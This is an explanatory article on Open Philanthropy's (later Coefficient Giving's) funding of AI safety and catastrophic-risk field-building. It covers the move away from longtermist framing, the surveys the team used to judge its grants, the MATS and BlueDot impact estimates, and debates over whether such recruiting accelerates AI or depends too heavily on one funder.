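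David Nash also preferred to name the specific causes, because more people, especially senior professionals, were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a category. Zabel agreed that some recruiting should do this, but she still wanted a broader label for introducing background ideas, such as the difference between existential and global catastrophic risks.

### From longtermism to catastrophic risk

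By late 2023 the argument had spread beyond Zabel's essay. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) described a general move among effective altruist organisations from longtermism to global catastrophic risk. The examples included Zabel's essay, her team's new name and changes at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. Barnes guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of the move. Barnes thought the new language would probably bring in more money and people, and welcomed this, but also thought it hid some important differences.

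For a longtermist, a disaster that kills 99% of people is far less bad than one that kills everyone, if the survivors recover, but the term "catastrophic risk" covers both. The term also leaves out the quality of the future. If preventing extinction leads only to a future worth 1% of what it could have been, improving that future could add up to 99 times as much value as preventing extinction did. People recruited to prevent catastrophes might never consider working to improve the future in this way, or other longtermist projects such as reforming institutions.

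Barnes also questioned the new case itself, because people who care only about those alive today might do more good by improving the lives of people or farmed animals directly. If longtermism turned out to be false, impartial altruists should therefore switch causes, but people recruited without a commitment to impartiality would not. It also seemed somewhat deceptive to Barnes for recruiters who still held longtermist views to change their stated reason for marketing purposes.

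Zabel replied two days later that she agreed with some of these concerns and thought they deserved a lot of weight. But she said public relations was not her main reason, and cited the 2022 draft as evidence. She had noticed that people doing outreach often focused on catastrophic risks or AI, yet used older terms that described their interests less well. Since then, she had come to expect transformative AI sooner, which had moved her substantially towards "global catastrophic risk".

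The draft's date rules out the possibility that she changed her mind because FTX's collapse in November 2022 had damaged effective altruism's reputation. Reputation still played some part in her thinking, as she noted in the published essay that effective altruism's public relations advantage over existential risk had shrunk greatly in the previous year and might have disappeared. Her reply to Barnes did not address the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying. Arepo thought Barnes overstated its importance, arguing that effective altruists were too confident that civilisation would recover from a collapse and spread beyond Earth.

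Michael Townsend, then a researcher at Giving What We Can, also denied that its change was about public relations. The charity wanted a category that would suit donors with different reasons for giving, and had found some of the arguments in Zabel's essay compelling. It was also not obvious that the new language would be more popular. David Moss, who had worked on message testing at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, knew of no study that directly answered the question and said such tests often gave surprising results.

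Rethink Priorities later tested the different messages in surveys and experiments, noting that the debate had gone on with almost no data. Longtermism consistently did worse than the alternatives, while reducing global catastrophic risks was relatively popular. Specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness generally did better than effective altruism or longtermism, as Nash would have expected. These results measure what people like, which is only loosely related to what would make them change careers.

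### The new name and the new funding calls

Open Philanthropy renamed both Zabel's team and the larger division to which it belonged, which had been called the Longtermism team. Barnes asked about the change in October 2023, during a public question session about a hiring round (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues 2023, *AMA*). Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety, replied that people did not need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI and biology, which was also Zabel's central point. Staff had chosen among several names after a survey. Cotra said the change reflected no sharp break with what the organisation had recently been doing and implied no particular change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name for this part of Open Philanthropy.

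The funding calls changed more slowly. In the 2021 request for outreach projects, Bergal and Zabel hoped for a world where effective altruism and longtermism were routine topics in intellectual circles. One of their invented examples was a summer programme in Berkeley with a $20,000 scholarship that required students to engage substantially with effective altruism. But they already included some projects that started from the risks, such as a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science students. In August 2022, a month after Zabel wrote her memo, Rose still described the team's aim as increasing the number of people trying to improve the long-term future.

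The clearest change came in August 2024, when two calls replaced the 2021 request. In the call on transformative AI, Rose and Bergal ask for projects that bring people into work on its risks, including people from outside computer science. They do not ask applicants to promote any philosophy. Their examples include a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced AI systems from theft or attack. This is close to what Zabel had proposed, although her name is not on the call.

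Open Philanthropy also continued to offer funding for recruiting through effective altruism. Its other new call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, lists effective altruism among its subjects and gives the movement's main conferences as an example of past grants. In 2026 the funder's *Career Development and Transition Funding* was still available to people who wanted to improve the long-term future, as well as people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks.

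Open Philanthropy also separated the two routes in its funding for student groups. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, would take over funding for effective altruism groups, while Open Philanthropy would keep the AI safety groups. Rose said the team valued student groups as much as before, which suggests the split was not a judgement in favour of AI safety. Small grants took a lot of staff time, and the Centre already worked closely with the organisers. Open Philanthropy later passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that specialises in supporting them, for similar reasons.

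Gertler (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, said that the renamed funder's relationship with effective altruism had not changed. The capacity-building team's grants would now come from two funds, one for AI and one that could still support effective altruist work on catastrophic risks. By March 2026, though, the team was spending most of its effort on AI. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, thought that before 2023 many more of the people doing important AI safety work had come through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encountered AI safety directly. If her dates are right, the change began before the 2024 calls, so the funder's new wording cannot have started it. Zabel's explanation, that AI progress had made the danger easier to see, fits the timing better.

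## Evidence that the funding worked, and the case that it did harm

Zabel's team ran long surveys in 2020 and 2023 asking people what had brought them into the field, partly to judge its own grants. Many respondents credited programmes the team funded. But the team mostly surveyed people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, so it is hard to tell how many would have done so without those programmes.

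### The 2020 survey

Zabel managed the first survey, which ran from September to November 2020. As Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways*, it was by invitation only. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested people whose careers they thought would be especially valuable, and Zabel adjusted the list using her own judgement and colleagues' opinions. The rough test for suggesting someone was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. The team invited 242 people and 217 responded. It offered $200 for completing the questionnaire, which Rose guessed took about three hours.

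*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. For undergraduate study alone, the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism community. The respondents were also much more involved in effective altruism than that community as a whole.

The questionnaire first asked people to name up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. The 867 answers ranged from particular organisations to "my mom", and slightly under half clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, from those that had hindered them a lot to those that had helped them a lot. Rose converted the ratings into points. For example, if someone said an organisation had both slightly hindered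 them (−1) and helped them (+3), it received the average, one point. The team also calculated a second version of the results that gave people more weight if advisers expected their careers to do more good.

The best-scoring items received about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total. Zabel and Rose had thought a wider gap plausible, with a few efforts having more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did well on several measures. So did the writings of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. These scores are shares of credit and are not adjusted for cost, so they do not show whether a dollar did more good at 80,000 Hours or in a student group.

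On one measure, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit, and some of these people received credit comparable to that of whole organisations. This fits Zabel's emphasis on the time of committed people.

University groups received about 65% to 75% of the credit that went to groups of any kind. Rose's instalment on groups (2021) attributes 40% to 55% to Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone. Their groups were older than many others, which gave them more time to influence people, and the advisers may have known more of their members. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said this role was an important part of the effect. A group may therefore help its organisers a lot even if it does little for most of the students who attend.

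Rose thought most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, largely before Zabel took charge of the programme. The results could help Zabel decide what to fund, but they are weak evidence about the grants she later made.

### The 2023 survey

The second survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when Zabel's programme was growing quickly. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal reports that 60% of respondents, who were not choosing from a list, named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding among their four most important influences. The table shows some of the influences they named.

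| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and related conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

MATS is now one of the team's largest grantees, but it had only just started in the period the survey covered, so its low score is weak evidence about its value. The survey is also weak evidence about the effects of the much larger sums the funder has spent since. Bergal warned against treating the results as up to date, though she thought many of the same influences still mattered a great deal.

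She also warned that the sample might be unrepresentative, because the team had found some respondents through organisations that do capacity building. Open Philanthropy's role in running the survey may also have prompted people to think of projects it funded. The team tried to correct for some of these effects when using the data, but Bergal does not give a corrected figure.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that this kind of work succeeds. 80,000 Hours may well be right, but it has a stake in that conclusion because the team funds it and it came second in the survey.

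### How much would have happened anyway

Neither survey had a comparison group, which is a more basic problem than who paid for them. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 results were mostly success stories, which reveal little about people who considered this work and then turned away. If 80 members of a student group entered the field, a survey of people in the field could record those 80 whether the group had changed all their careers or none of them, and it would miss anyone the group had put off. Comparing members with similar people who had never joined would help.

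To claim credit for a career, the funder also has to show that the programme changed what the person did and that the grant made the programme possible or better. Even a respondent who is right about the programme's effect on them may not know whether another donor would have funded it.

The personal accounts Bergal collected in 2026 show how much the first effect can vary. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said Apollo definitely would not exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that knowing people at Oxford who already cared about AI safety might have made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell said he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Bergal chose these people because she thought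 they were doing valuable work, and said the selection was partly cherry-picked.

The difference matters for her main argument, which she calls the multiplier effect. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on direct work nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. But if the friend would have joined six months later anyway, the gain is half a year of work, or about 1% of a 40-year career. That half year would count for much more if the most important work has to happen in the next few years.

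80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact. Its courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. That would be impressive for a team of seven, but the 10% is an assumption. 80,000 Hours also reports in the same article that just over 1,000 people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2025. Even allowing for growth and looser definitions, BlueDot's former students must make up a large part of the field. When most people in a field have taken the same introductory course, the fact that someone took it is weak evidence that it led them to join.

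MATS asked its former participants more directly what difference it had made, and published the results in 2024 as *MATS alumni impact analysis*. Of the 72 respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Asked about their publications, 78% said that these possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. However, only 46% of eligible alumni responded, and the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly". The survey also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. They seem to have valued the mentors and fellow participants more than the money.

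Some of the better evidence comes from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that he said had a different philosophy from MATS about how to get more research done. He told Bergal it was very unclear which approach was better, but that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed. He thought events had discredited any rule of thumb that would have advised people against working on MATS early.

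### Whether recruits speed up AI

A programme that changes many careers still does harm if it steers people into the wrong work. Ryan Kidd of MATS listed several criticisms of rapid growth in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). One was that training programmes encourage people who end up doing capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful and so leaves less time to make it safe. Kidd called the concerns real and important.

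When a reader raised this again under Bergal's post, another answered with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. It improves even though half the recruits go into capabilities, because safety started with so few people. But this reasoning depends on the ratio being what matters. The extra 500 capabilities researchers might also bring dangerous AI closer, which would make the better ratio less valuable because safety researchers would have less time to work.

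The same commenter used the MATS survey to argue that the real split was far better than half and half, with about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. That figure compares the 1.4% of respondents working on capabilities (one person out of 72) with the 49% employed in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and it leaves out independent researchers.

*MATS alumni impact analysis* lists two more alumni in capabilities work who replied too late to be included in the statistics. The alumni's own labels do not cleanly separate capabilities work from safety work. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was at a scheme for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

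A commenter from MATS later reported, from data that followed alumni over time, that eight were in safety roles for every one in capabilities. That is 12.5 in capabilities per 100 in safety, about four times the earlier estimate of 3. The commenter still thought the programme did far more good than harm, guessing that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. On either guess, the difference between 3 and 12.5 per 100 hardly matters, so the argument depends almost entirely on the guess, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

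Another reader questioned whether everyone counted on the safety side should be. Work that makes today's models behave reliably may help companies build and release stronger ones, without solving the harder problem of controlling a system much more intelligent than its makers. If so, some of the people MATS counts as successes are also speeding up AI development. This reader had once held the most extreme version of this view but no longer did.

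One commenter made a broader version of the objection, arguing that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had, loosely speaking, resulted from efforts to build a community around existential risk. The commenter thought that capacity building has probably done much more harm than good if those companies count, though it was not clear that they should. DeepMind and OpenAI existed before Zabel took over the programme, so this is mainly a criticism of the tradition she joined and expanded.

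Her team's evidence does not settle the matter, because it rests on a different view of those companies. OpenAI was one of the 34 items in the 2020 survey, and Rose placed it in a second tier of helpful influences. It scored much better once the team weighted the answers, because its employees tended to receive high weights and tended to say that working there had increased the good they could do. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count some of those answers as evidence of harm.

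Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought it plausible, though not obvious, that capacity building had done more harm than good if one blamed it for the AI companies. But Habryka argued that such a broad accounting should include the benefits too. The same community had worried publicly about AI for many years, which made it one of the few groups people now turn to when deciding what to do about AI. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI.

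Habryka's main complaint was that some programmes undermine what others have achieved. Habryka's rough test was where a programme sends people. By this test, harmful programmes mostly send them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while good ones put them where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. This test would count against some placements that the funder's surveys treat as successes. Bergal's team surveyed staff of AI companies, among others, and her personal accounts include safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

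Bergal agreed with Habryka that harms and benefits should be counted equally broadly. She doubted that the companies' founding had sped up AI enough to take away much useful time. She thought that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. She added that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that today's programmes can accelerate it only slightly. This last point is her strongest, but it defends current grants better than the early ones.

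She also accepted that capacity building can do harm in other ways, by misrepresenting important ideas, putting off potential allies or giving influence to people who make the field worse. Her best guess was that groups focused on catastrophic risks had done much more good than harm, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, but she did not set out her reasoning in detail. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, though it admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

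### Whether newcomers have enough time

Other critics worry that recruits will arrive too late to help. A commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028, guessed that half the people starting on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research. On this view, funders should already be spending less on introductory programmes.

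Bergal replied that the concern applied mainly to work with much younger people, such as high school students. In other cases, she had often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. Another commenter had seen the same even among high school students.

The 2020 survey suggests a slower process. Rose estimated that two to four years often passed between someone first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas and becoming involved enough for the advisers to recommend them. The two estimates measure different things, since people can do useful work before a funder's advisers notice them. There are also more programmes now to help people start. But someone who first hears about AI risk today may still take longer than Bergal's examples suggest.

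Her reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. A recruit who becomes useful in 2027 could still fall behind AI systems in 2028. Another commenter offered a better defence, arguing that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks and what they might do about them, and very little comes from research. The original critic agreed that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications. If this is right, it favours training different kinds of people in the programmes. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowship.

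Recruits also bear some of the risk. One reader said they had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests, including some with experience in other valuable causes. Others replied that the field needs many kinds of skill, and that able people often stay out because they underestimate themselves. One said that two doctors with public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk, though such examples don't show how often a change of field goes well. One MATS alumnus had been applying for suitable AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt their chances of making a difference.

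Another commenter proposed that the funder share this risk, at least when it wanted someone to start a capacity-building project. If the project failed and its founder could not find another decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected few claims, because most of these founders would soon find work.

### Dependence on one funder

Most of this evidence comes from a funder that many people in the field rely on. The 2020 survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so respondents who hoped for a grant had a reason to be polite. To counter this, the questionnaire invited criticism, even if it was based only on a gut feeling. Open Philanthropy scored among the top ten influences, but Rose advised readers to mostly ignore that result.

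Outsiders cannot fully check the team's conclusions. The team published only the highest scorers on each measure, because it feared that low scores would damage organisations more than the evidence justified. Rose offered to discuss sharing more with people who could use it in their work. The team shared the weights for individual careers only with the people working on the survey and the few advisers who had helped assign them. Rose said ranking people this way felt weird and risky, and stressed how uncertain the numbers were. Keeping the weights secret protected respondents from embarrassment, but it also meant that people could not see or correct a major funder's estimates of how much good they would do.

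Organisations that evaluate themselves also depend on this funding. *MATS alumni impact analysis* thanks Open Philanthropy and several other donors, and says that MATS could not run its next programmes without them. MATS therefore had an obvious interest in the results, though this does not make its figures wrong. It also published unflattering comments from alumni and a correction to its list of people in capabilities work.

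Ollie Base raised the same problem in 2023, when he disagreed with Zabel about how to recruit and noted that people have an incentive not to contradict a funder in public. Zabel had said the year before that she was willing to fund well-informed critics. That might help a critic who applies for a grant, but it does little for an existing grantee who keeps quiet for fear of losing funding.

New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, because grantees would have somewhere else to apply. But a commenter on Bergal's post expected some of the new money to come from donors connected with Anthropic. Grantees might then find it no easier to criticise AI companies, since some of their new funders would have made their money from one.
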